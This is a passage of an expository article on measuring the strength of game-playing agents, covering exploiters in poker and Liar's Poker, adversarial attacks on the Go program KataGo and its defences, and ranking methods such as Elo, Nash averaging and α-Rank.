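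Rudolph and colleagues say they haven't established their hypothesis in general. Four of the five games resemble one another. They tested only one version each of NFSP, PSRO and a regret-based method, although dozens of variants exist. The algorithms that did worse might have done better with other settings. Preliminary experiments suggested that exploitability was still falling for all the algorithms after 10 million steps, so longer training could change their ranking.

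Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later added a qualification in *NashPG*, which combines PPO with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy and periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. NashPG typically ended with lower exploitability than MMD, so a game-theoretic addition can help a policy-gradient method. They also replaced R-NaD's update rule with PPO and left the rest unchanged. In the larger games this removed much of R-NaD's disadvantage, which suggests that R-NaD did poorly because of its update rule rather than its underlying theory.

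### Training an exploiter

When a game is too large to calculate exploitability exactly, researchers can freeze a checkpoint and train a new agent, an exploiter, only to beat it. The exploiter's reward curve is easier to interpret because its opponent no longer changes. The exploiter's average winnings estimate a lower bound on exploitability, for the same reason that local best response gives one.

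*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki et al., 2025) used exploiters to test Solly, an agent for Liar's Poker. Players hold hidden digits and bid on how often a digit appears across all hands. Each player must raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone challenges, the bidder can raise once more or stand by the bid. The bidder then wins 1 unit from each opponent or pays 1 to each, depending on whether the bid is correct. Solly learned by self-play with a version of R-NaD, on a reduced game with three digits per hand.

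For the three-player game, Dewey and colleagues trained a separate exploiter for each seat, with frozen copies of Solly in the other two. Each exploiter trained for a million steps using a deep Q-network, which learns to predict the value of each action. Every 5,000 steps, the researchers turned off its random exploration, scored it over 1,000 rounds, and reported a rolling average of the last ten scores. The exploiters won about 1.0 unit a round against a Solly with only 10,000 steps of training, and about 0.25 against later checkpoints. An exploiter that won every round with a successful bid would average 2 units, the maximum.

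This gives a more informative training curve than Solly's own reward, which averages zero across the seats throughout self-play. The exploiter also found a weakness that matches against people couldn't establish. In the two-player game, five expert players won 4 units per 100 hands from Solly, with a standard error of 10, so the result is compatible with no difference. The exploiter won 12 units per 100 hands over 1,000 hands, with a standard error of 3.

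Yu and colleagues computed exact exploitability in four games and trained exploiters in three larger ones: Liar's Dice with five dice, Battleship and no-limit hold'em. Each exploiter used PPO, had the same network design as the policy it attacked and trained for 10,000 updates. Using the same exploiter budget for every algorithm makes the comparison fairer, but that budget was small compared with the 250,000 updates used to train the MMD policies.

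Yu and colleagues therefore added head-to-head matches of 1,024 games, repeated with five seeds. NashPG beat MMD by 0.111 ± 0.023 in hold'em, but its leads of 0.008 in Liar's Dice and 0.004 in Battleship were smaller than the variation between seeds. The order of the algorithms broadly agreed with the exploiters' results, which gives some support to the ranking but doesn't show how much exploitability the exploiters missed.

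Training several exploiters with different seeds can give a tighter lower bound on exploitability than training one. Each exploiter's score is a lower bound, and the highest is the most informative, so averaging them would weaken the bound. Because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one, the researcher should replay the winning exploiter on new games before reporting its score.

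### Why a failed exploiter proves little

An exploiter that wins shows that the opponent's policy has a weakness, but a loss or break-even result could mean either that the policy is strong or that the exploiter searched badly. Lisý and Bowling provide unusually clear evidence of bad search because they tested different exploiters against the same opponent. The table gives winnings in whole big blinds per hand.

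| Frozen opponent | Exploiter | Winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Always calls | Local best response, fold or call only | 0 |
| Always calls | Local best response, may bet from the first round | 34 |
| Always calls | Local best response, may bet from the third round | 49 |
| Always calls | True best response | about 50 |
| Hyperborean 2013 | Local best response, 56 bet sizes from the first round | 0.6 |
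| Hyperborean 2013 | Local best response, 56 bet sizes from the third round | 5.1 |
| Program that distinguishes every hand | Local best response, program's own bet sizes | −0.5 |
| Program that distinguishes every hand | Full best response, program's own bet sizes | 0.09 |
| Program that distinguishes every hand | Local best response, 56 bet sizes from the third round | 2.4 |

An exploiter that can only fold or call wins nothing from a player that always calls, even though such a player is about as weak as a poker player can be. Against the poker program Hyperborean, an exploiter won eight times as much when it had to wait until more cards were visible before betting, because its early bets had made Hyperborean fold before putting much money in.

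The program in the last three rows had solved a version of the game that distinguished every card but allowed only a few bet sizes. An exploiter limited to those bet sizes lost half a big blind a hand, which on its own might have suggested that the program was nearly unbeatable. A full best response with the same bet sizes won a little. Once the exploiter could also use other bet sizes, it won 2.4 big blinds a hand, because the program had to treat those bets as if they were sizes from its simplified game.

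Learned exploiters have similar weaknesses. Dewey and colleagues found that theirs needed an unusually high learning rate to keep from stalling, and a stalled exploiter would have made Solly seem less exploitable than it was. Making the exploiter's hidden layers four times as large didn't help it win more, so limited network capacity is a less likely explanation for its low score. This test doesn't show whether a different algorithm or longer training would have raised the score.

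A falling exploiter score is ambiguous in the same way. Solly's drop from 1.0 to 0.25 probably reflects real improvement, since it is large and the exploiters had the same budget at each checkpoint. But part of the drop could come from weaknesses that became harder to find and would still lose just as much when exploited. Running the same exploiter in a smaller version of the game, where the exact answer is available, helps check this. If it finds 90% of the true exploitability there, a low score in the large game is more trustworthy than if it finds 30%, although it may still miss weaknesses in the large game.

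### More than two players and general-sum games

With three or more players, playing a Nash equilibrium policy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. If all three choose at random, none can gain by changing policy alone, so they are in equilibrium. But if two of them agree to match each other every round, the third differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 a round. A test that changes one policy at a time can't detect this vulnerability to collusion.

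Strategies from different equilibria also don't necessarily form an equilibrium together. All three players showing heads is an equilibrium, and so is all three showing tails, but a player trained for heads loses 2 a round against two players trained for tails. The other players also mattered when Solly played two copies of OpenAI's o3 language model. One copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues attribute the difference to the copies' predictable bids, which revealed information to the next player. Solly's exploiters had always played with two copies of Solly, so their scores don't measure how Solly performs when neither of the other players is Solly.

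In a general-sum game, even one with two players, a player's gain from deviating can differ from the other player's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2, while the cooperator loses 3. A researcher has to decide which of these to report, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game they are always equal.

Neither quantity distinguishes a good equilibrium from a bad one. In the stag hunt, switching to an exact best response would gain a player nothing whether everyone hunts stag or everyone hunts hare, so a researcher would still need to compare the payoffs of the two equilibria.

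## Go: superhuman programs with a learnable weakness

The poker programs that lost heavily to local best response had been roughly even against one another. The best Go programs were a harder target because they were already far stronger than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can compute an exact best response, and a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

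KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play. For any position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, a tree search uses both outputs to examine possible continuations. The network then trains to reproduce the search's choices and to predict who won.

KataGo was superhuman by every ordinary test. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) rated it at about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional, and at 4,500 when it searched 512 positions per move. The top human on the same rating list had 3,845 points. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either of the weaknesses they went on to find.

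### Passing too early and misjudging rings

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a much smaller network to beat it. The exploiter could only place stones or pass, like any player. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network about any position. Its search used the outputs to predict KataGo's replies. Because the exploiter started from random weights, it first played early, weak checkpoints of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a stronger checkpoint or to an opponent with a larger search budget.

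The first exploiter learned to make KataGo end the game too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass consecutively. The exploiter secured one corner and scattered stones through the area KataGo controlled. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them, but under the computer rules in these games, KataGo got no points for that area while the stones remained. KataGo passed anyway, then the exploiter passed and won.

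KataGo had trained under these scoring rules, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for human-style play, so its losses reflect a weakness in its play rather than a disagreement about scoring. The weakness was easy to remove, however. The exploiter could not win once KataGo searched 32 positions per move, and it lost all 1,000 games against a version with a hand-written rule against early passing.

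Wang and colleagues then trained a second exploiter against the version with that rule, and it learned to exploit a more serious weakness. It builds a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a large ring of stones. The exploiter then gradually surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo fails to defend it until capture is unavoidable. In one game the team analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189 with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found.

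| Exploiter | Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Exploiter's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early passing | none | 1,048 | 99.9% |
| Ring, against the version with the passing rule | none | 1,048 | 100% |
| Ring, against the version with the passing rule | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Ring | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Ring | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Ring | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the true figure in the last row could be anywhere from just under 60% to just over 80%. More search helps but is not a practical fix, because searching ten million positions took more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. In five positions taken from games that KataGo had lost, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion positions.

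David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the network passes information around the ring, counts the same empty neighbouring points several times, and so rates the group as much safer than it is. Wang and colleagues tested whether the shape mattered by changing the colour of a single stone, which broke a ring but altered the score by at most one point. Many KataGo checkpoints then evaluated the position very differently. This is good evidence that the ring shape matters, but it doesn't establish Wu's explanation.

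Exploiting the weakness also didn't require querying KataGo's network. A Go expert on the team studied the exploiter's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. The exploiter won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against.

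### Telling an exploit from better play

A stronger Go player would also beat KataGo, so a high win rate does not by itself identify an exploit. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a cycle in which the exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats a baseline player, and the baseline player beats the exploiter.

Human amateurs completed the cycle. A novice on the team beat both exploiters, and the ring exploiter earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level, over more than 2,300 games on the public server. The test was imperfect because the exploiter still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since their exploiters often did badly even against other KataGo checkpoints. The cycle included one of the strongest Go players in existence, although earlier researchers had argued that games like Go become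 more transitive as players improve.

They also track how much compute the exploiter uses, both in training and during play. Without that condition, training KataGo for longer or letting it search more deeply would count as an attack. They estimate that training the ring exploiter took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and it searched 600 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later put the training figure at 10%. Low compute isn't enough to identify an attack either, because a more efficient training method might produce a better all-round player with little compute.

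The three-way test can miss a real weakness. If a strong program learned the ring technique, amateurs would not beat it and the cycle might disappear, even though KataGo would still make the same misjudgement. A lopsided win rate against KataGo with little compute would still be a reason to look for a specific flaw.

### Which statistics gave a warning

Elo ratings did not reveal this weakness. KataGo's rating came largely from games between Go programs, and Elo assigns each player one number, which can't represent a cycle. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo rates about 5,120 when it searches 4,096 positions per move. An exploiter that beats it 97.3% of the time would therefore rate about 5,750 on those games alone. A novice had beaten the exploiter, but the Elo formula would give even the highest-rated human ever, at 3,877, only about one chance in 47,000 against it.

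A Go program can become more vulnerable as its rating rises. Tseng and colleagues trained two new programs from scratch and played successive checkpoints of each against the original ring exploiter. The programs lost to it more often as they became stronger.

KataGo's own forecasts were much more revealing. In games against the ring exploiter, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered that estimate only one move before losing the ring. In a sample of 250 passing games, KataGo always estimated its chance at above 99.5% after its final move and predicted an average win of 135 points. It won three of these games. In the other 247, its pass led to a loss by an average of 86 points. The exploiter's network estimated its own chance at 98.6%, close to the actual 98.8%, so a neural network could learn to judge these positions correctly.

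Score margins would also have looked unusual. Few games were close, because the ring exploiter usually either captured a huge group or lost almost the whole board trying. Game length is a weaker signal, but in the game decided at move 189, play continued for another 109 moves after KataGo could no longer save its position.

Game length did expose a fault in one of Tseng and colleagues' training runs. An exploiter had learned to prolong games until they reached the 900-move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board. At one stage 59% of games ended this way. Counting such games as losses for the exploiter reduced the share to 22%, and penalizing them more heavily than ordinary losses brought it to zero.

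All of these signals except the ratings come from games against an exploiter. Ring-shaped groups are rare in normal play, so the same statistics collected in self-play would probably have shown no problem. Test positions with known answers can provide unfamiliar situations with less effort. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand that Black can always win by following a simple rule, yet KataGo lost as Black in 40% of games against itself from that position. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for such situations automatically, without training an exploiter.

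### Three defences

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original exploiter won none of its 400 test games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further, using about half the compute of its original training, and it won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues tested two defences of their own and later networks from KataGo's training run. The compute column gives the exploiter's total training compute as a share of the compute used to train the program it attacked.

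| Program | Exploiter | Positions searched per move | Compute | Exploiter's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | ninth in the series | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
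| After nine rounds of defence | ninth in the series | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | separately trained | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The "gift" exploit was new and did not involve a ring. KataGo gave away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating earlier board positions prevented it from capturing one back. After KataGo's developers added examples from the two exploiters that had beaten the December network, the ring exploiter's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the gift exploiter's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then developed the larger-ring exploiter by further training an older one, which took less than 1% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

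Their second defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest exploiter and training the exploiter against the improved KataGo. The final program could beat all the exploiters it had trained against, but the ninth, which it had not faced in training, won more than half its games at 4,096 positions. The defence gave some protection against the separately trained exploiter in the table, which won 81% of its games at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096. The defence also made the program somewhat weaker at normal Go, and it lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo.

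Versions of the program from rounds five, six and eight had seemed more robust because the exploiters trained against them did poorly. The ninth exploiter beat those versions too, so the earlier exploiters had probably searched badly.

The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might cause the ring problem. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly top-human strength, but a ring exploiter still won 78% of games against it.

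That exploiter had used more than four times as much compute as the program it attacked, so the result doesn't meet Wang and colleagues' compute condition. Most of that compute came from the original exploiter. A single test position is more persuasive. Black was winning, but the transformer program estimated White's chance of winning at 80%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%.

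To a human player, the ring attacks are all much the same, and the remedy is to capture the small group inside before losing the ring around it. But the networks seem to have learned to handle only particular kinds of ring, since moving the ring or changing the shape of the inner group made the attack work again. Defending against a known exploiter took little compute, but in the nine-round experiment, finding new exploits took 18 times as much compute as learning to block them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because playing an opponent with identical strength and reasoning does little to encourage exploration, but their experiments can't rule out a more general limitation of deep learning.

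A defence therefore needs testing against exploiters trained specifically to beat it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for learned attacks on single agents. It compares 432 attacker configurations against six defences and finds that configurations that work well against one defence often fail against others.

### KataGo in 2026

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger and stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that month. Their results make it likely that a new ring exploiter would beat those as well, but its win rate and the compute needed to train it are unknown.

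*'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか* (technews, 2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone handicap and won the last game by defending and securing territory. The match therefore provides little evidence about rings, and the need for a handicap suggests that KataGo is still well ahead in normal play.

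A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could beat the best programs by playing chaotic, apparently stupid moves, even after giving them nine handicap stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remarks fit what Wang and colleagues' expert had done, but he was talking about top programs in general and didn't test a particular one, so they don't establish how often the method would beat a current KataGo network.

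### Average-case and worst-case strength

KataGo is still far stronger than people in normal games. Tseng and colleagues estimate that its December 2023 and May 2024 networks are superhuman even when they search only 64 positions per move. The forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes the opposite view, on the grounds that strong human players can beat the best programs.

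The two sides measure different things. Average-case strength is how well a program does against the opponents it usually meets, while worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent best suited to beat it. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the original KataGo's exploitability when it searched 4,096 positions per move was at least 0.946 out of a possible 1. Average-case strength is mostly enough for reviewing ordinary games, but worst-case strength matters much more when a frozen program is deployed against opponents who are free to study it.

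In Kuhn poker, researchers can calculate a policy's exploitability and call the policy sound if the result is zero. Nobody can make that calculation for Go, and neither people nor programs can play it perfectly. Calling a Go program's play genuine strategy therefore requires specifying which opponents it withstands and how much compute they may use. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring the least training compute that an exploiter needs to reach a chosen win rate. The compute used by any successful exploiter is an upper bound on that minimum, since another exploiter might need less.

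Their other standard uses human judgement. A program fails if an ordinary skilled player who took over at certain moments, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. A program could meet this standard and still play far from perfectly. None of the defended programs met it, because even an amateur would have avoided the losing moves.

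## A card-game league: conflicting rankings and cycles

KataGo beat amateurs, amateurs beat the ring exploiter, and the exploiter beat KataGo, so no ranking is consistent with all three results. Similar cycles can appear among agents not trained as exploiters, so the "best" agent depends on how one counts wins. Ananda Kumar measured this in *Alpha-Kitten*, using agents trained to play Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game.

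Each player starts with eight cards. The players take turns playing cards and then drawing from a pile of 35. A player who draws the pile's one Exploding Kitten without holding a Defuse card loses. Neither player can see the other's hand. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1, with no shaping rewards, so an agent can't score well without winning.

### Five training recipes

In league training, the learner plays against a pool of opponents instead of only its current self. This pool contained some fixed opponents and gained a frozen copy of the learner every 10,000 games. Opponents were chosen uniformly at random 30% of the time. Otherwise, each opponent had a selection weight of x(1 − x), where x is the fraction of recent games the learner had won against it. This weight favours even matches because it is largest when x is one half.

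Copies of the learner gradually outnumber the fixed opponents. In a recipe called A-plus, Ananda Kumar counteracted this by choosing only from the fixed opponents 40% of the time. At the end of training, 58–60% of A-plus's games were still against fixed opponents. Recipe A was the same but without this restriction.

In both recipes, the network began by copying agents from five different algorithms and a hand-written bot. In B-grpo and B-ppo it copied six checkpoints of a single algorithm, and in D it started from random weights. Each recipe had one league run with PPO and one with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each game's result with the learner's average over a batch of games. This made ten runs of 1.25 million games.

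The evaluation took another 1.33 million games. Ten checkpoints from each recipe played a 50-agent round robin, with 500 games per pair. The top 20, all from GRPO runs, then played 2,000 games per pair in a playoff. They also played four outside opponents: a random player, the hand-written bot and two language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B.

| Recipe | Average reward late in training | Language models' wins against it | Its wins against random player | Its wins against hand-written bot | Mean playoff rank |
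|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 0.59 | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| A | 0.63 | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| B-grpo | 0.32 | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| B-ppo | 0.46 | 13.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 18.0 |
| D | 0.52 | 12.4% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 10.0 |

B-grpo had the lowest average reward in training but the best results in the playoff. The training rewards aren't comparable, because each learner faced a different pool of opponents. B-grpo's games were also close to even. The learner always moved first in training, which is an advantage, so it would have averaged a reward of about 0.27 against an exact copy of itself.

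### What the outside opponents tested

A-plus was the hardest recipe to beat for all four outside opponents, but only the two language models were absent from all training. A-plus's training pool included the other two, the random player and the hand-written bot, so its results against them partly reflect that training.

The language models are a fairer test, but they were weak players. Qwen won exactly half its games against the random player, and Gemma won 66%. The hand-written bot was no stronger, since both models beat it more often than they beat the random player. These results support the claim that A-plus was good at punishing weak play, but they are little evidence of how it would do against a strong, unfamiliar opponent.

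The playoff provides some evidence on that. A-plus had never played against the other recipes' league agents either, and its three entrants finished 16th, 17th and 20th against them. The test is only partly independent, because the recipes shared a network design and, in some cases, the agents they copied.

Ananda Kumar suggests that more games against fixed opponents make an agent weaker within the league but more robust outside it. This trade-off doesn't seem strict, because the playoff champion, a B-grpo checkpoint, beat all 19 rivals and also won 92.2% of its games against the language models. The A-plus agents won 92.5–92.8%, a difference well within the margin of error of about four points.

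Each recipe also has only one seed. The three A-plus entrants are checkpoints of one run and the five recipe A entrants are checkpoints of another, so comparing the recipes means comparing two runs. New seeds could reverse the result.

### Games won and opponents beaten

Bradley–Terry ratings use the same formula as the Elo ratings in the painting game. It is simpler to write as the odds that player i beats player j, where r is a player's rating:

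odds = 10^((rᵢ − rⱼ)/400)

A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. After every game, Elo changes each player's rating by the difference between the result and the predicted probability, multiplied by a constant, often 32. With that constant, if two players have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. Bradley–Terry instead uses all the games at once to find the ratings that make the recorded results most probable.

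Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show that fitted ratings reproduce each player's total expected wins. If every pair plays equally often, the ratings therefore put players in order of games won, which can differ from the order by opponents beaten:

| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against C | Games won | Opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 45% | 90% | 67.5% | 1 |
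| B | 55% | | 52% | 53.5% | 2 |
| C | 10% | 48% | | 29% | 0 |

Agent A has the highest rating because it crushes C, although B beats both of the others.

The rankings also conflicted in the 50-agent round robin. Recipe A's final checkpoint came first by games won, with 58.5%, but eighth by opponents beaten, with 38 of 49. The later playoff champion won slightly fewer games, 57.0%, but beat 47 opponents. In the playoff, recipe A's checkpoint came second by rating despite losing to 11 of its 19 opponents. It averaged 64.6% of the games against the eight opponents it beat, and it lost to the other 11 narrowly, averaging 46.1%.

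An agent's worst matchup is a better guide to its worst-case strength than its total wins, which reflect its average strength. Recipe A's checkpoint won only 37% of its games against its hardest opponent in the round robin, so its exploitability is at least about 0.26. The champion won at least 49% of its games against every opponent.

### Why no single rating can represent a circle

If A beats B more than half the time, A needs a higher rating than B. If B also beats C and C beats A, then B needs a higher rating than C, and C a higher rating than A. No three numbers can satisfy all of these conditions.

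The odds formula gives a more exact test. Under this formula, the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A multiply to 1, because each rating is added once and subtracted once in the exponent. If three agents in a cycle each win 60% of their games against the next, each of the odds is 1.5 and their product is 3.375. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that ratings can match all the win rates only if this product is 1 for every trio. The product for the table above is about 0.1, so ratings can fail to match the win rates even when one agent beats everyone.

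In one example with three Go programs, a version of AlphaGo that used only its value network beat a version that used only its policy network in 70% of games. The policy version beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Ratings fitted to a larger group of programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three matchups. Giving each program two extra numbers to represent cycles corrected both predictions.

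In the Exploding Kittens round robin, 15% of the trios among the top 20 agents formed cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. That is more than half the 25% expected if every match were a coin flip. Some of these cycles could be noise, since 500 games leave a margin of error of about four percentage points on each win rate. But in 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent won by more than the margin of error. Chance would produce about five such results if the ratings ranked the agents correctly.

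Cycles also make an agent's rating depend on which other agents are in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues consider a cycle of three agents, A, B and C, in which each beats the next 90% of the time and all have an Elo rating of zero. Adding a second copy of C, which beats A and loses to B, lowers A's rating to −63 and raises B's to 63, although neither agent has changed. The Exploding Kittens playoff had a similar imbalance, because nine of its 20 agents were checkpoints of one B-grpo run.

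### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to remove the effect of copies. It first converts each win rate to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so 90% becomes 2.2, 50% becomes zero and 10% becomes −2.2.

The resulting table defines a new game in which two players each choose an agent, or a random mix of agents, and receive the log-odds of their choice beating the other's. The method then finds an equilibrium mix, which no agent can beat on average. If there are several, it uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Each agent's score is its average log-odds against that mix.

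The equilibrium mix gives each of the three agents in the 90% circle a weight of one third. Against this mix, agent A averages ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 2.2 − ⅓ × 2.2 = 0. B and C also average zero, so the method ranks all three equally. If a second copy of C joins, A and B each keep a weight of one third, the two copies of C share the remaining third, and every score is still zero.

If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight. The method therefore measures agents against the strongest available opponents, and adding weak players doesn't help anyone. But the results still depend on which agents are in the field. KataGo, for example, would have ranked first in a field of ordinary Go programs.

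### α-Rank

Nash averaging of this kind is for two-player zero-sum games. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) also handles general-sum games and games with more players. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies α-Rank to games whose state changes as the agents act.

In a symmetric two-player game, α-Rank models a population whose members all use the same agent. Occasionally one member switches to another agent at random. Members tend to copy whichever agent earns more, so the newcomer either takes over the population or disappears. Its chance of taking over is:

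(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd))

Here d is the newcomer's payoff minus the existing agent's when the two meet, m is the size of the population and α sets how strongly members favour the higher payoff. If the payoffs are equal, the chance is 1/m.

For the 90% circle, a newcomer that beats the existing agent has d = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With α = 10 and m = 50, it takes over more than 99.9% of the time, while a newcomer that loses has practically no chance. A population using A therefore moves to C, then to B and then back to A. In the long run it spends a third of its time on each agent, and these shares are the α-Rank scores, so the three agents tie again.

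Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing. At that point the ranking depends only on which agent beats which, not on the margin. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, the equilibrium weights were 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, but α-Rank gave each move a score of one third. A high score therefore means that other agents in the table rarely displace the agent, and it doesn't measure how often a player should use that agent.

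### When one win rate changes by a point

The results of Nash averaging can change abruptly after a tiny change in the data. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B and B beats C about 82% of the time, while A and C are almost even. If A wins 49.5% of its games against C, the three agents form a cycle, but at 50.5% A beats both of the others.

*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoother equilibrium. It subtracts a penalty from each player's payoff, such as a multiple of the sum of the squared weights, so that concentrating weight on one agent is penalized more than spreading it. The table shows the weights or shares of A, B and C under each method. The last row applies such a penalty, a quarter of the sum of the squared weights, to the same log-odds.

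| Method | A wins 49.5% against C | A wins 50.5% against C |
|---|---|---|
| Nash averaging | 49.7%, 0.7%, 49.7% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| α-Rank, very high α | 33%, 33%, 33% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| α-Rank, α = 10 and m = 50 | 84%, 8%, 8% | 99.9%, 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Equilibrium with penalty | 56%, 3%, 41% | 57%, 2%, 41% |

Under Nash averaging, C's weight falls from almost half to zero. B's score also drops from 0 to −1.51, although its own results have hardly changed. Distinguishing a 50.5% win rate from an even record takes about 38,000 games, far more than the 2,000 per pair in the Exploding Kittens playoff. These drops are less serious for someone who wants a mix to play, because the old mix is still almost unbeatable.

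α-Rank jumps too when α is very high. A moderate α softens the change, but then the result depends on the chosen value. Smoothing the equilibrium has a cost as well. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an earlier smoothing method gave more stable results but lost the protection against copies.

Researchers can also report how uncertain a ranking is. In *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) calculated how many games are enough to get a correct α-Rank result with high probability. This number grows with the inverse square of the smallest payoff gap that matters, so halving the gap quadruples the number of games. Their sampling method adds games only for comparisons that remain unclear. They also computed the range of scores compatible with the remaining uncertainty, which would have exposed the problem in the example above.

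Ma and colleagues designed their method for choosing agents in different contexts, such as particular prompts, tasks or groups of users. The method computes a separate equilibrium for each context, and every agent with a positive weight in that equilibrium counts as a winner. In Exploding Kittens, the seat would be a natural context. The learners trained only as first player, but the evaluation alternated seats, and the first player won 63.4% of the round-robin games. Separate tables for the two seats could reveal agents that play badly when they move second.

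### Checkpoints as a ladder or a cycle

The same methods can show whether a single run is making progress. A researcher saves checkpoints at regular intervals, plays every pair against each other and arranges the win rates in training order. If the checkpoints form a ladder, each one beats all the earlier ones and loses to all the later ones. If they form a cycle, a checkpoint's results alternate between wins and losses as its opponents get further away in training.

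In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) made such tables for a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors in which agents remember the last three rounds. They trained PPO agents with different rules for choosing opponents and saved 100 checkpoints from each run.

| Opponent in training | Pattern among checkpoints |
|---|---|
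| Current self | Cycle: each beats its recent predecessors, but results against older ones alternate |
| Any past checkpoint, with recent ones favoured | Cycle |
| Any checkpoint from the later half of training so far | Usually beats that half, but loses to some older checkpoints |
| Any past checkpoint, chosen uniformly | Nearly a ladder |
| Equilibrium mix of past checkpoints (PSRO) | Mostly upward, but checkpoints after the 37th lose to the 20th–26th |

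Each pattern comes from one run, although Hernandez and colleagues describe the behaviour as typical of many. They played only 30 games per pair, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. A single surprising result is therefore weak evidence, but a band of losses to neighbouring checkpoints is much harder to attribute to noise.

Two measures summarize the table: the share of pairs in which the later checkpoint wins, and the share of trios that form cycles. A perfect ladder scores 100% and 0%, while coin flips would give about 50% and 25%. Nash weights are also useful, because a ladder puts all the weight on the last checkpoint and a cycle spreads it out. However, they can be unstable here too. In the PSRO run, the 92nd checkpoint had the largest weight among the first 92, at about 3%, but its weight fell to about 1% when the table included the last eight.

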